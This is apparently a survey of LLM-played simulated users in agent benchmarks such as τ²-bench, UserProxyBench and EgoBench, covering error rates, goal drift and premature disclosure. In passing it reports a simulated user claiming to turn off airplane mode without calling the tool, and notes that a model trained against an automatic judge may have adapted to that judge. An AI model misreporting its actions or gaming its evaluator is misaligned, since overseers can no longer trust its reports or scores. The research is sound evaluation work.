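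The model also has every secret from the first turn. The prompt for Yuki Nakamura, who wants to close her credit card, has to mention the fee waiver to forbid her from asking for it. If the agent asks, "Is there anything that would change your mind?", a customer who didn't know about the waiver might say, "Not really, it's just too expensive." A model given the prompt might say, "Maybe if you dropped the fee for a year", which gives the agent the solution. Shi and colleagues warn that many simulated users act as "unwitting oracles" because their prompts reveal what will happen later. Their own prompt for Yuki has some of this risk, which a later section discusses as premature disclosure.

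The model has to infer moods and counts from the transcript, so it can get them wrong. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the simulated user should try to book for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. When the agent reports that Monday has failed, the user asks for Friday instead of Tuesday. A rule about patience is harder to follow, because the model must also determine whether "Let me see what I can do" counts as a refusal.

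When a prompt specifies a probability, the model has to make the random choice itself. For example, an author might want customers to accept a voucher in 30 percent of conversations and write that figure into the prompt. When the agent offers "a $50 voucher instead of a refund", the model's actual probability of accepting could be 5 percent or 95. It can't correct the rate across conversations because each one starts afresh. At temperature 0, the setting in τ²-bench, it should make almost the same choice whenever the transcript is the same. A program can solve this without a dynamic prompt by making the random draw before the conversation and writing "accept" or "refuse" into an otherwise static prompt.

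In the basic set-up, nothing outside the model checks the simulated user's reply before the agent receives it. In one published τ²-bench conversation, the agent asks a retail customer to confirm that the list of changes is complete. The customer confirms, adds "Please proceed", and includes the stop marker in the same message, which ends the conversation before the agent can modify the order. A simple program could have detected that the database had not changed.

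### Error rates in τ²-bench and τ-Knowledge

To find out how often such errors happen, Barres and colleagues sampled conversations in which gpt-4.1 played both the user and the agent, and had two annotators review each one. The annotators checked every user turn against the general guidelines, the task instruction and the tool results, and judged whether it continued the conversation naturally. They classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and as benign otherwise.

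Shi and colleagues did a similar check for τ-Knowledge. For each of their 97 tasks, they sampled two conversations with different agents. Two annotators with customer-service expertise labelled every user message.

| Domain | Model playing the user | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-4.1 | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-4.1 | 50 | 40% | 12% |
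| τ²-bench, telecom | gpt-4.1 | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| τ-Knowledge, banking | GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 194 | not given | 2% |

Barres and colleagues state in a caption that telecom had no critical errors, but their table lists three, and their text gives the matching figure of 6 percent. The number of conversations with errors fell from 20 in retail to 8 in telecom, which is unlikely to be chance, though the fall in critical errors from six to three could easily be.

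These rates look much worse than the 2 to 4 percent for τ-bench's airline users, but Yao and colleagues counted only failures that the user caused, while Barres and colleagues counted every breach of the instructions, even in conversations that succeeded.

Critical errors by the simulated user limit how high any agent can score. If 12 percent of retail conversations contain one, even a perfect agent would average only about 88 percent. The effect on pass^k is larger. If errors occurred independently in each run, the perfect agent's pass^4 would be 0.88⁴, or about 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.78 for telecom and 0.92 for banking. Errors probably recur in the same difficult tasks, which would make the true pass^4 somewhat higher, but they can still make a reliable agent look inconsistent.

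### Why tighter tasks produce fewer errors

The domains differ in the kinds of error as well as the totals. In the 100 airline conversations, the annotators found 19 breaches of the conversation rules, 15 invented or misstated details, 11 omitted constraints and 2 premature endings. In retail, they found 11 rule breaches, 2 invented or misstated details, 4 omitted constraints and 3 premature endings. All eight errors in the 50 telecom conversations were premature endings, in which the simulated user sent the marker for a transfer to another agent before the agent had called the transfer tool.

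The difference makes sense given what each customer has to do. Sophia Silva, an airline customer, wants the same flight she took on May 10, plus a seat for a second passenger. She will pay at most $500 and should drop the second passenger only if the price is higher. She also wants an aisle seat and a middle seat together, no insurance, and to pay with a single certificate. A telecom customer has one complaint and one test of success, and the phone's tools supply the facts, so the model playing that customer has less to keep track of and fewer chances to make up details.

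If a simulated user has to get n points right and misses each one independently with probability e, the probability of an error-free conversation is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 3 percent, that is 86 percent for 5 points and 54 percent for 20. These values are illustrative, but the same model can look reliable in one domain and unreliable in another even if it follows instructions equally well in both. In telecom, the tools don't help the model decide when to end the conversation, and all the remaining errors involved that decision.

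*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for delegating everyday tasks to agents, narrows the user's role further, citing the τ²-bench error rates as a reason. Its simulated user can only answer questions about details missing from the request and correct a wrong value while there is still time to change it. The 199 multi-turn validation tasks contain 268 hidden details, with a median of one per task, so it is fairly easy to check each reply against the hidden details. This restriction makes the user more dependable, but it also means the benchmark can't test how an agent handles a complaint or a new request from the user.

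The low error rate in τ-Knowledge is harder to explain by tight prompts alone. Its prompts give the model conditional rules for the important moments, often with suggested wording, but customers like Jordan Chen have more to keep track of than someone with a broken phone connection. Shi and colleagues also used a newer user model, GPT-5.2, which they chose partly because it made few critical errors. The better model may well account for more of the improvement than the better prompts.

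### The user keeps the task but loses the manner

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, split each τ-bench instruction into parts and tracked every part through the conversation. This can show which parts of a prompt the model tends to neglect, which an error rate per conversation doesn't. Each part is a piece of the user's profile (facts, personality or mood), a policy (a rule of conduct, such as revealing little about oneself), a task objective, a detailed requirement or a preference. GPT-4o split the instructions, and Qwen-2.5-72B updated the status of each part after every turn.

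The table shows the percentage of parts that Llama-3.3-70B followed when given an ordinary static prompt. This model had the best average in both domains. An objective or requirement also counts as followed if the user made a proper attempt but the agent or system prevented its completion.

| Part of the instruction | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 97.4 | 91.7 |
| Policies | 65.6 | 46.1 |
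| Task objectives | 98.1 | 99.6 |
| Requirements | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Preferences | 92.9 | 100.0 |

The simulated customer nearly always asks for the right things, but often stops behaving as instructed. None of the other four models followed 60 percent of the policies in either domain. This weakness rarely shows up in the final database, but it can still affect the agent's score, since a customer who should reveal little but talks freely makes the task easier.

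Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A policy counts as broken for the whole conversation after a single lapse, whereas a preference counts as followed once the user has expressed it. The automatic judge was also least reliable on policies, agreeing with human annotators on 73 percent of them, compared with 86 percent of all parts. Even so, the difference between 46 and 100 percent in retail is so large that the model is very probably worse at keeping to the user's manner.

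Mehri and colleagues also read about 50 conversations with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and sorted the failures by hand. In 33 percent of the failures, the user forgot or mixed up parts of the goal, for example by returning an item it was supposed to exchange. In 23 percent, it contradicted the instruction, for example by inventing the number of a credit card it was not supposed to have. In 21 percent, it ended the conversation too early or not at all. It ran out of turns in 12 percent and fixated on one part of the goal in 11 percent.

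Giving the model the current status of every part before each reply makes the prompt dynamic. In the airline domain, this raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 81.8 to 87.2 percent but left that of Llama-3.3-70B unchanged at 90.6 percent.

A second approach trained small models to track the goal themselves, so that they could work from a static prompt again. Training on conversations about 1,000 retail and travel goals, followed by reinforcement learning, raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the airline tasks from 82.7 to 91.5 percent, slightly above that of the prompted model ten times its size. Its retail average rose by about one point, but its score for retail policies fell from 40.8 to 38.2. The training reward and the test scores came from the same kind of automatic tracking, so part of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the judge.

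### Steady decay or a plateau

If a model gradually drifts from its prompt, it should depart from the prompt more often towards the end of long conversations. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this drift keeps growing. They compared three open models playing τ-bench customers (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B) with GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for what a user faithful to the goal would write.

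At each turn, the test model and the reference see the same conversation. Each assigns probabilities to the possible continuations y, and the distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log [qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)]

Here qₜ is the test model's distribution and pₜ is the reference's. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and grows as the test model puts more probability on continuations that are unlikely under the reference. A separate model, o1, also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the user's profile, goal and situation.

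The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns, and in some cases fell slightly. The result was similar in a second experiment, where models had to rewrite a passage in a formal style for eight turns while new instructions pushed them towards a chattier style.

Dongre and colleagues then restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 of the τ-bench conversations. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent, depending on the model, and average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. In some cases, drift resumed after the reminder.

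To estimate the level at which the divergence settles, they fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one tends to rise, and the average change is zero at D* = −a/b. All six fitted slopes were negative, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. This is weak evidence for such a force, because the slopes would also be negative if the divergence fluctuated at random around a constant level. High values would then usually be followed by lower ones, and the expected slope would be −1. Four of the six estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The data therefore support a constant level, but not any particular mechanism that maintains it.

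The estimates of that level also give mixed support for reminders. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

The experiments suggest a plateau rather than steady decay, at least for small open models in short conversations. But the plateau can be at a poor level, as the average rating without reminders was below 3 out of 5. The divergence includes harmless differences in wording between a model and GPT-4.1, so a high value doesn't always mean that the simulated user has drifted from its goal.

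### Why long tasks still fail more often

Even when the error rate per turn is constant, longer tasks are less likely to succeed. A simulated user that makes an error on 1 percent of steps will complete about 90 percent of 11-step tasks without error, but only 68 percent of 38-step tasks. The plateau that Dongre and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the decline that Teja and colleagues measured at Amazon.

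Teja and colleagues wrote 500 travel workflows of 11 to 38 steps, each with an instruction of around 929 words. A user might have to book a hotel, then a train, or a taxi if that fails, and then a restaurant at a time that depends on when they arrive. Each booking has a list of options to try in order. A script sets in advance which attempts succeed, so nearly all departures from the expected path come from the simulated user. A workflow counts as a success only if the user makes every request in the right order with the right details.

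With a plain static prompt, Qwen3 32B completed 25.2 percent of the workflows and the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 completed 84.6 percent. Success rates fell as the path grew longer, and Teja and colleagues attribute most failures to goal drift. They tested only open models and expect the strongest commercial models to do better.

The agent's style mattered almost as much as the choice of model for the simulated user. Qwen3 235B, as the user, completed 62.8 percent of the workflows when the agent stated only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8 percent when the agent repeated the details of each attempt. In one workflow, the user had a list of five cars to try when booking a taxi. It stopped after three and moved on to the restaurant with the less informative agent, but reached the fourth, which was available, when the agent repeated each car's name.

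The agent's messages thus serve as the simulated user's memory. This is a problem for benchmarks that compare agents, because the simulated user keeps to its prompt better with an agent that habitually recaps than with one that writes "Sorry, that didn't work." The resulting difference in scores looks like a difference in the agents' ability to solve the task.

### Notes and second looks

Teja and colleagues tried several ways to make the simulated user less dependent on the agent's recaps. Repeating the whole goal on every turn lowered success from 72.6 to 64.2 percent with an agent that gave only brief replies. This seems to conflict with the reminders in the τ-bench experiment, but those reminders came only twice, and o1 rated general fit, not exact order. A repeated list also doesn't record which options the model has already tried.

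Asking the model to keep a written summary raised success to 80.0 percent. A structured record of which options had been tried and which remained, without their outcomes, reduced it to 35.0 percent. In 252 of the 500 runs, the simulated user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars on the list.

The best method, ReUST, has the model note the current task, the outcome of each attempt and the next action before it writes its message. The model receives these notes again on the next turn, while the original instruction stays fixed. Success rose to 93.2 percent, and the standard deviation across five agent styles fell from 12.4 to 2.0 percentage points. But the method requires a capable model. With Qwen3 32B, success dropped from 25.2 to 16.8 percent.

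Another option is to check each message before the agent sees it. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tests coding agents that have to learn about a software problem by talking to the person who reported it. Llama 3.3 70B plays this person. Its static prompt contains the full problem report and one of five personas, and forbids it to run code or pretend to have done so. The same model then checks each draft reply against a list of eleven violations, including invented facts, oversharing and claims to have seen code that the agent never showed. If it finds a violation, a further call rewrites the draft. A program also checks simple limits such as length.

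Human annotators examined 120 dialogues for faithfulness to the report, pursuit of the goal and respect for the user's limited abilities. The revision step raised the share of dialogues that were correct on all three counts throughout from 82.5 to 97.5 percent. The largest gain was in respecting the user's limits, from 87.5 to 99.2 percent of dialogues.

Without revision, 84.1 percent of messages were fully correct, nearly the same as the share of fully correct dialogues. The faulty messages must therefore have clustered in a few dialogues, since they would have spoiled many more if spread evenly. They probably clustered because a simulated user that had once claimed to run code continued in the same way with that claim in its history. Rewriting the first faulty message keeps it out of the history, which may be why early correction helps.

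The check needs at least one extra model call per reply, and a model may miss its own mistakes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, uses a separate judge to compare the user's messages and tool calls with the hidden instruction. For example, the judge checks whether the user communicated every essential request, but doesn't penalise the user for withholding a detail that the agent never asked about. Such a judge can identify unreliable conversations but doesn't repair them.

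Better user messages may not change an agent's measured performance much. Gholami and colleagues, who use a similar check-and-rewrite step in ToolTurns, caution that repairing individual turns does not necessarily change the scores for whole dialogues. Most of the simulator errors in τ²-bench were benign, so correcting them would make the simulated customer follow its prompt more closely but would not necessarily change which tasks the agent solves.

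## When the user gives information and what the score misses

A simulated user can make a task easier in a way that the task reward doesn't measure. For example, Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer who wants to return a water bottle, might give her name and zip code in her first message. Her facts are correct and the agent can still reach the right final database, but it no longer has to ask who she is.

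An agent that receives everything in one message doesn't have to notice that a detail is missing and ask for it, remember that detail ten messages later, or revise a plan made before it had all the information. The timing of information is therefore part of what a multi-turn benchmark tests.

### One request in five pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much it matters when the user gives information, by giving language models the same tasks in one message or spread over several. One task is a school maths problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. The paper splits this problem into five pieces, called shards. The first shard of every task contains the overall question, which here is how long it will be before Jay is ready for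 a snowball fight. The other four mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

If the pieces arrive in that order, a model that answers after the fourth will get three hours. But Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so the right answer is five hours, and the model has to discard its earlier result to reach it.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with access to all the pieces and the conversation so far. Each turn, it may reveal only one piece, which it chooses to fit the conversation and rephrases. The model under test is not told that more information is coming. Whenever it proposes a complete answer, a program extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no pieces remain, and the best answer counts. This rule favours the piecewise condition, because a model that receives five pieces gets up to five attempts.

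Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions from six kinds of task, with ten runs per condition. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the information came in pieces across several messages, losing an average of 39 percent of the single-message score. Rewording explains little of this loss, since the models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when they received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message.

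The task closest to τ-bench is function calling, which uses requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The average success rate across the 15 models fell from 90.0 to 50.8 percent. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3.

Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. This suggests that in a tool benchmark, how quickly the user gives information could affect pass^k, which requires success in every run, more than the ordinary success rate.

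The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on their own wrong answers. Restating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, still well below the 93.0 percent it reached with the full instruction from the start. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, forgetting can't be the whole problem. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that this message also told the model its earlier answers were wrong. They also tried warning the models in advance that details might arrive later, but this improved scores by only about one point.

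Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should read in English, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the entire answer to the snowball problem. Laban and colleagues conclude that giving information in pieces does the most harm when each new detail can alter the whole solution.

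These conversations mainly test remembering and revising. The simulated user supplies another piece of information on every turn, so a model receives all of it even if it never asks a question. Asking is a separate difficulty, as GPT-5.5's results in AppWorld-UL showed.

### The same tasks with 2026 models

Newer models still have the problem. When Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved the most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent.

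Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a similar split between programming and the other tasks. They gave 414 of the same tasks to eight models and scored only the last answer. Average accuracy fell from 91.7 percent with one message to 55.4 percent over several turns. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9 points in programming, from 97 to 88 percent, but 44 points in function calling, from 95.2 to 51.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3 points in programming and 45 in function calling. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the result to questions whose answers require several facts and reports that letting the model search for documents doesn't remove the loss.

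Averaged over the eight models Chen and colleagues tested, the function-calling score fell from 94.8 to 45.6 percent, which is no better than in 2025. But part of that loss may come from the scoring. Suppose a user asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and, a turn later, 15 minutes of Maroon 5. A model might write one call after each message. Both would take effect in a benchmark that executes calls. If the program compares only the last answer with the full list of expected calls, the Taylor Swift call is missing and the model fails.

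A replay experiment fits this explanation but also fits others. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. Function-calling scores rose by 22.3 points on average, while programming scores fell by 13.3. Without its earlier calls in the history, a model may be more likely to write out the complete list. It also has no wrong guesses to build on, which is the explanation Li and colleagues investigate.

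The percentages therefore don't transfer directly to τ-bench. Its database keeps the effects of earlier calls, which should help an agent that works step by step, but it also keeps the effects of mistakes. A wrong guess in the snowball problem does no harm if a later answer is right, whereas an agent that cancels a flight before hearing all of the customer's conditions may be unable to restore the booking.

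### When several turns help

Turn-by-turn disclosure can also make a task easier. *EgoBench* compares how tool-using agents perform under the two arrangements. Its 1,590 tasks refer to short first-person videos, for example of a shop shelf. A customer might ask the agent to check whether the wine on the left costs more than $100 and, if so, to add the cheapest sweet wine of the same origin to the cart. The agent has to recognise the bottle, look up its price and origin, and update the database.

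In the static mode, the simulated user states all the requirements at once. In the easy multi-turn mode, the user gives them one by one, and in the hard mode, the user may also become impatient, mention irrelevant details or leave the conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent made all the required tool calls and left the database in the right state.

| Agent | Several turns, easy | Several turns, hard | Everything at once |
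|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 27.0 | 41.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 24.7 | 15.9 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5V Turbo | 11.2 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 24.8 | 17.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.0 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.3 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 Omni | 12.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Three agents did better in the static mode, where they received all the information at once, than in the easy multi-turn mode, and five did worse. Liu, Niu and colleagues read individual cases and found that the simulated user was doing some of the agent's work by presenting one requirement at a time, which divided the task into steps. It also caught mistakes, for instance when an agent said it had found a bitter wine after the customer had asked for a sweet one. In the static mode, an agent that asks the user a question fails the task immediately, which may account for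 some of the low scores.

EgoBench differs from the snowball problem because its customer withholds whole steps, so a later message needn't overturn an earlier result. The customer also objects when something goes wrong, while Laban's simulated user only adds the next piece of information. A user who says everything at the start could therefore help one agent and hurt another, depending on how well the agent plans on its own.

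Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that the choice of score can change which mode looks easier. The model reached the right database in 52.7 percent of the static tasks and 40.9 percent of the easy multi-turn tasks, but it made all the required tool calls in 43.8 percent of the static tasks and 47.1 percent of the easy multi-turn tasks.

### Scoring the simulated user

In benchmarks of the τ-bench family, the user is supposed to control the pace, but the reward measures only what the agent achieves. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) added a separate score for the user. The agent was always GPT-5.5, and seven models each played the customer once in each of 375 tasks (114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking).

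The score measures instruction fidelity, meaning how closely the user follows its prompt, and not how human it seems. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria about the user's conduct. Each criterion had to cite a passage in the user's instructions, and a transcript had to be able to show that the user had broken it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then applied them to the dialogues without knowing which model had played the user. For dialogue i with m criteria, the result is

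fᵢ = 1[cᵢ₁ passes] × 1[cᵢ₂ passes] × … × 1[cᵢₘ passes]

where each factor is 1 if the user meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The User Fidelity Score is the average of fᵢ over all dialogues, in other words the share of dialogues in which every criterion passes. This is strict, given an average of 5.7 criteria per task.

| Simulated user | Cost per dialogue | Agent's mean task reward | Fidelity, all domains | Fidelity, telecom |
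|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 31B | $0.018 | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 |
| Gemma 26B | $0.015 | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.006 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | $0.025 | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.014 | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the user simulator changed. With one run per task, the margin of error on that 15.2-point difference is roughly six points either way, so the choice of simulator almost certainly had an effect. Excluding GPT-5.4 mini halves the range to 7.6 points across the other six simulators, and the gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to be meaningful.

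An agent can earn a high reward even when the simulated user breaks its rules. With Qwen3.6 35B as the user, the agent earned its third-highest reward, although this user broke at least one rule in almost 40 percent of dialogues. Across all seven simulated users, the user broke at least one rule in 24.4 percent of the dialogues in which the agent succeeded.

The same model wrote and applied the grading criteria, so if it got a rule wrong when writing a criterion, it would probably make the same mistake when grading. Human checking was limited to one of the two authors, who read ten tasks in full and reviewed 50 further criteria and judgements. In telecom, a program also compared the user's actions on the phone with those the task required. The user had skipped a required action in 54 dialogues, but still passed every criterion in 23 of them. The telecom fidelity scores are therefore somewhat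 too high, although Jain and Sandhu found that adding the program's check would not change the ranking of the seven users.

### John Smith gives his number

The standing rules for every simulated user include the sentence "Disclose information progressively" and require the model to wait until the agent asks for a specific fact. The most common breach was premature disclosure, where the user gives information before the agent asks for it.

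In one telecom dialogue, Qwen3.6 35B plays John Smith, who needs help with his phone. His opening message includes, "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent was supposed to recognise that it had to identify the caller before opening an account, and to ask. Because the user has already given his name and number, it can look up the account at once. Both details are correct, and a polite customer might well begin this way. The agent solves the problem and receives a reward of 1, but the user's fidelity for the dialogue is 0 because a single broken criterion reduces it to 0.

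The final state and the reward are the same whether John Smith gives his number in the first message or the third. But a user who abandons the goal changes the final state. Jain and Sandhu call this goal deviation, which includes stopping too early and accepting an outcome that the instruction rules out.

For each combination of user model and domain, they compared the agent's pass rate in dialogues with and without each kind of failure. Goal deviation occurred 134 times and was associated with a drop of 51.5 percentage points. Premature disclosure occurred 480 times, but the average drop was only 4.3 points, and in the median combination the agent did 3.3 points better when the user disclosed information prematurely. EgoBench would lead one to expect this mixed result, because early information saves the agent some questions but also gives it more to handle at once.

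Each user played each task only once, so these comparisons are always between different tasks. If simulated users tend to give up in tasks that are hard anyway, some of the 51.5 points is due to the tasks rather than the users' behaviour. The contrast between the two kinds of failure is still believable because they affect the database differently. A return that the customer no longer asks for will be missing from the database, while a phone number given too early leaves no trace there.

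Early disclosure was associated with less work for the agent. Among successful dialogues, those with premature disclosure averaged 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions, and both differences had the same direction for all seven users. A customer who volunteers an order number, for instance, can save the agent a search through the account. This comparison has the same weakness as the pass rates, because tasks that invite early disclosure may also need fewer calls. But the agent's average number of turns fits this pattern too, correlating across the seven users at 0.955 with fidelity and 0.594 with task reward. Seven users is a small sample for a correlation, though the difference between the two values is large.

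For a business that wants to know whether an agent asks the right questions, the questions the agent didn't have to ask matter more than the unchanged reward. Two agents could score the same with a customer who volunteers a phone number, even if only one of them would have asked for it. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so their results don't show how often this would change a ranking. They also point to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on such dialogues and the reward shapes its later behaviour. An agent that trains with users like this John Smith gets full reward without asking who is calling, but whether it then asks less in practice remains untested.

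### The prompt or the model

Premature disclosure must be partly due to the model, not just the static prompt, which contains the phone number from the start. All seven models had the same instruction to disclose progressively, but their fidelity in telecom ranged from 0.254 to 0.781.

The tendency to disclose early also seems to be separate from general carelessness. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about disclosure, Qwen3.6 35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B dropped from fourth to last. The users' disclosure scores had a rank correlation of only 0.071 with their scores on everything else. In one telecom dialogue, Gemma 26B claims to be turning off airplane mode without calling the tool that does so, which is a different and worse fault than giving a phone number too early.

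The experiment can't separate a model's habits from the effect of reasoning, because the models ran with different reasoning settings. Qwen3.6 35B and GPT-5.4 mini, the two least faithful simulated users, reasoned before each reply. The two Gemma models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept its default setting.

Another study suggests that early disclosure is a habit of models trained as assistants. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had models re-enact conversations from chatbot logs, without tools. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both prompted to play the user, revealed 70 to 77 percent of the task in their first message, compared with 56 percent for the people in the logs. Models trained on real users' messages didn't reveal so much at the start, but two of them had conveyed only 68 and 80 percent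 of the task by the end. A model can be slow to disclose because it is following the natural pace of a conversation or because it has lost track of the task.

The prompt and the task also contribute to the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity of 0.912 in retail but 0.474 in telecom, although the general rule about disclosure was the same. Even the most faithful simulated user in telecom, Gemma 31B, broke at least one rule in 22 percent of its dialogues. The average across the seven simulated users was 45 percent, higher than in any other domain.

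This is surprising because telecom had the lowest error rate, 16 percent, when human annotators reviewed τ²-bench conversations. They reviewed a different model, gpt-4.1. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had breaches in 26 percent of telecom dialogues in the later study, so the choice of model probably explains much of the difference. The annotators may also have seen nothing wrong with a caller who gives his name before anyone asks. Error rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

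### Making the user wait

One remedy is to choose a more faithful model, which needn't be more expensive. Gemma 31B had higher fidelity than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a tenth of the cost per dialogue. Jain and Sandhu recommend setting a minimum fidelity and using the cheapest model that reaches it. One overall score can hide opposite weaknesses, so researchers who care about information gathering should look at the disclosure criteria separately.

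Other benchmarks have stricter rules about when the simulated user may reveal a fact. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tests whether models ask good questions about vague requests. Its simulated user has a list of hidden wishes and details, each with trigger words, and reveals a detail only if the question matches it. A language model judges the match by meaning, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" gets the budget even without the word "budget". The same question should get the same kind of answer every time, which makes it possible to compare how efficiently two models ask.

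The simulated user in *MultiVerse*, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash, declines to answer if the agent asks for something the agent could find with its own tools, such as a calendar entry. Without that rule, an agent could ask the user instead of searching.

These rules still rely on a model to withhold information it already has. A benchmark can avoid this problem in the opening message by writing the text in advance. ToolTurns, the benchmark by Gholami and colleagues, does this with a vague first request, so the model can't begin by giving a name and phone number. From the second message on, the simulated user needs the details in order to answer. A program can either rely on the model to wait or use a dynamic prompt to supply each fact only when it is due. The dynamic prompt is relevant to COMPASS's later results on slow disclosure.

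## How the user reacts to delay, refusal and error

Some of a customer's behaviour depends on what the agent has just done, unlike the rule against giving a phone number too early, which stays the same throughout the conversation. Customers lose patience after a second failed booking, complain when the agent ignores a remark, stop trusting its answers or give up. A model playing such a customer has to detect the event, take earlier ones into account and keep up the reaction in later messages.

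A static prompt can ask for these reactions, but simulated users often ignore such instructions. For example, the simulated user John Smith hardly showed the frustration his prompt called for. A program can instead detect the delay, refusal or error and produce the reaction itself.

### A user that can lose patience

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Jeonghoon Shim and colleagues at Seoul National University describe a program they built around τ-bench's simulated user. GPT-4.1-mini receives the usual static prompt and the conversation so far, and writes a cooperative message. Other model calls then inspect the message, and some change it before the agent sees it.

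Two of these modules keep the user on task. The first needs a list of the facts in the user's goal. For a passenger who wants to move a trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia, the list contains his user ID, the route, the new day, his wish for the cheapest economy flight and the refund method. After each user message, a tracker crosses off the facts it conveyed. If the user tries to end the conversation before every fact is crossed off, another model call adds the missing facts to the message and the conversation continues.

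The second module, the ending verifier, checks whether the user means to stop. In one conversation, the agent reads back the flight details and asks for confirmation. The simulated user tells it to go ahead but also adds the stop marker, the same mistake as in the τ²-bench retail conversation. Here the program removes the marker, so the agent can finish the booking.

Impatience has two triggers. One is a message in which the agent reports that it can't fulfil a request, which a model call detects. The other is delay, which the program assumes whenever the tracker shows that the user has provided everything but the agent hasn't yet completed the task. A trigger doesn't always cause an outburst. The program makes a random draw, and the probability of an outburst rises by 0.1 with each trigger. After n triggers, the chance that the user is still calm is

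P(calm) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability at trigger i. If the first trigger has a probability of 0.1, about half of all users will have had an outburst after three triggers, and 85 percent after five.

For each outburst, the program randomly picks an insult, a threat (such as legal action or bad publicity) or a demand to hurry up. It passes this choice and one of three anger levels to a model call that writes the text. After the first outburst, another call rewrites every later message in a dry, slightly sarcastic tone without changing the facts. The customer therefore never calms down, even if the agent solves the problem on the next turn.

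The delay trigger is rather crude because a customer who has already supplied every fact can become angry when the agent asks for the confirmation that τ-bench's retail policy requires. A customer who discloses everything in the first message reaches this point sooner.

### Which behaviours need a program

Impatience is one of four behaviours in the simulator, along with requests for services the agent can't provide, tangential talk and incomplete messages. Shim and colleagues derived the four from marketing research on difficult customers and from logs of conversations with chatbots.

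A static prompt can make the simulated user ask for unavailable services. Before the conversation, a model reads the list of the agent's tools and writes three extra requests that none of them can meet, such as a special meal on the flight. A program adds these to the task instruction, which then stays the same throughout the conversation.

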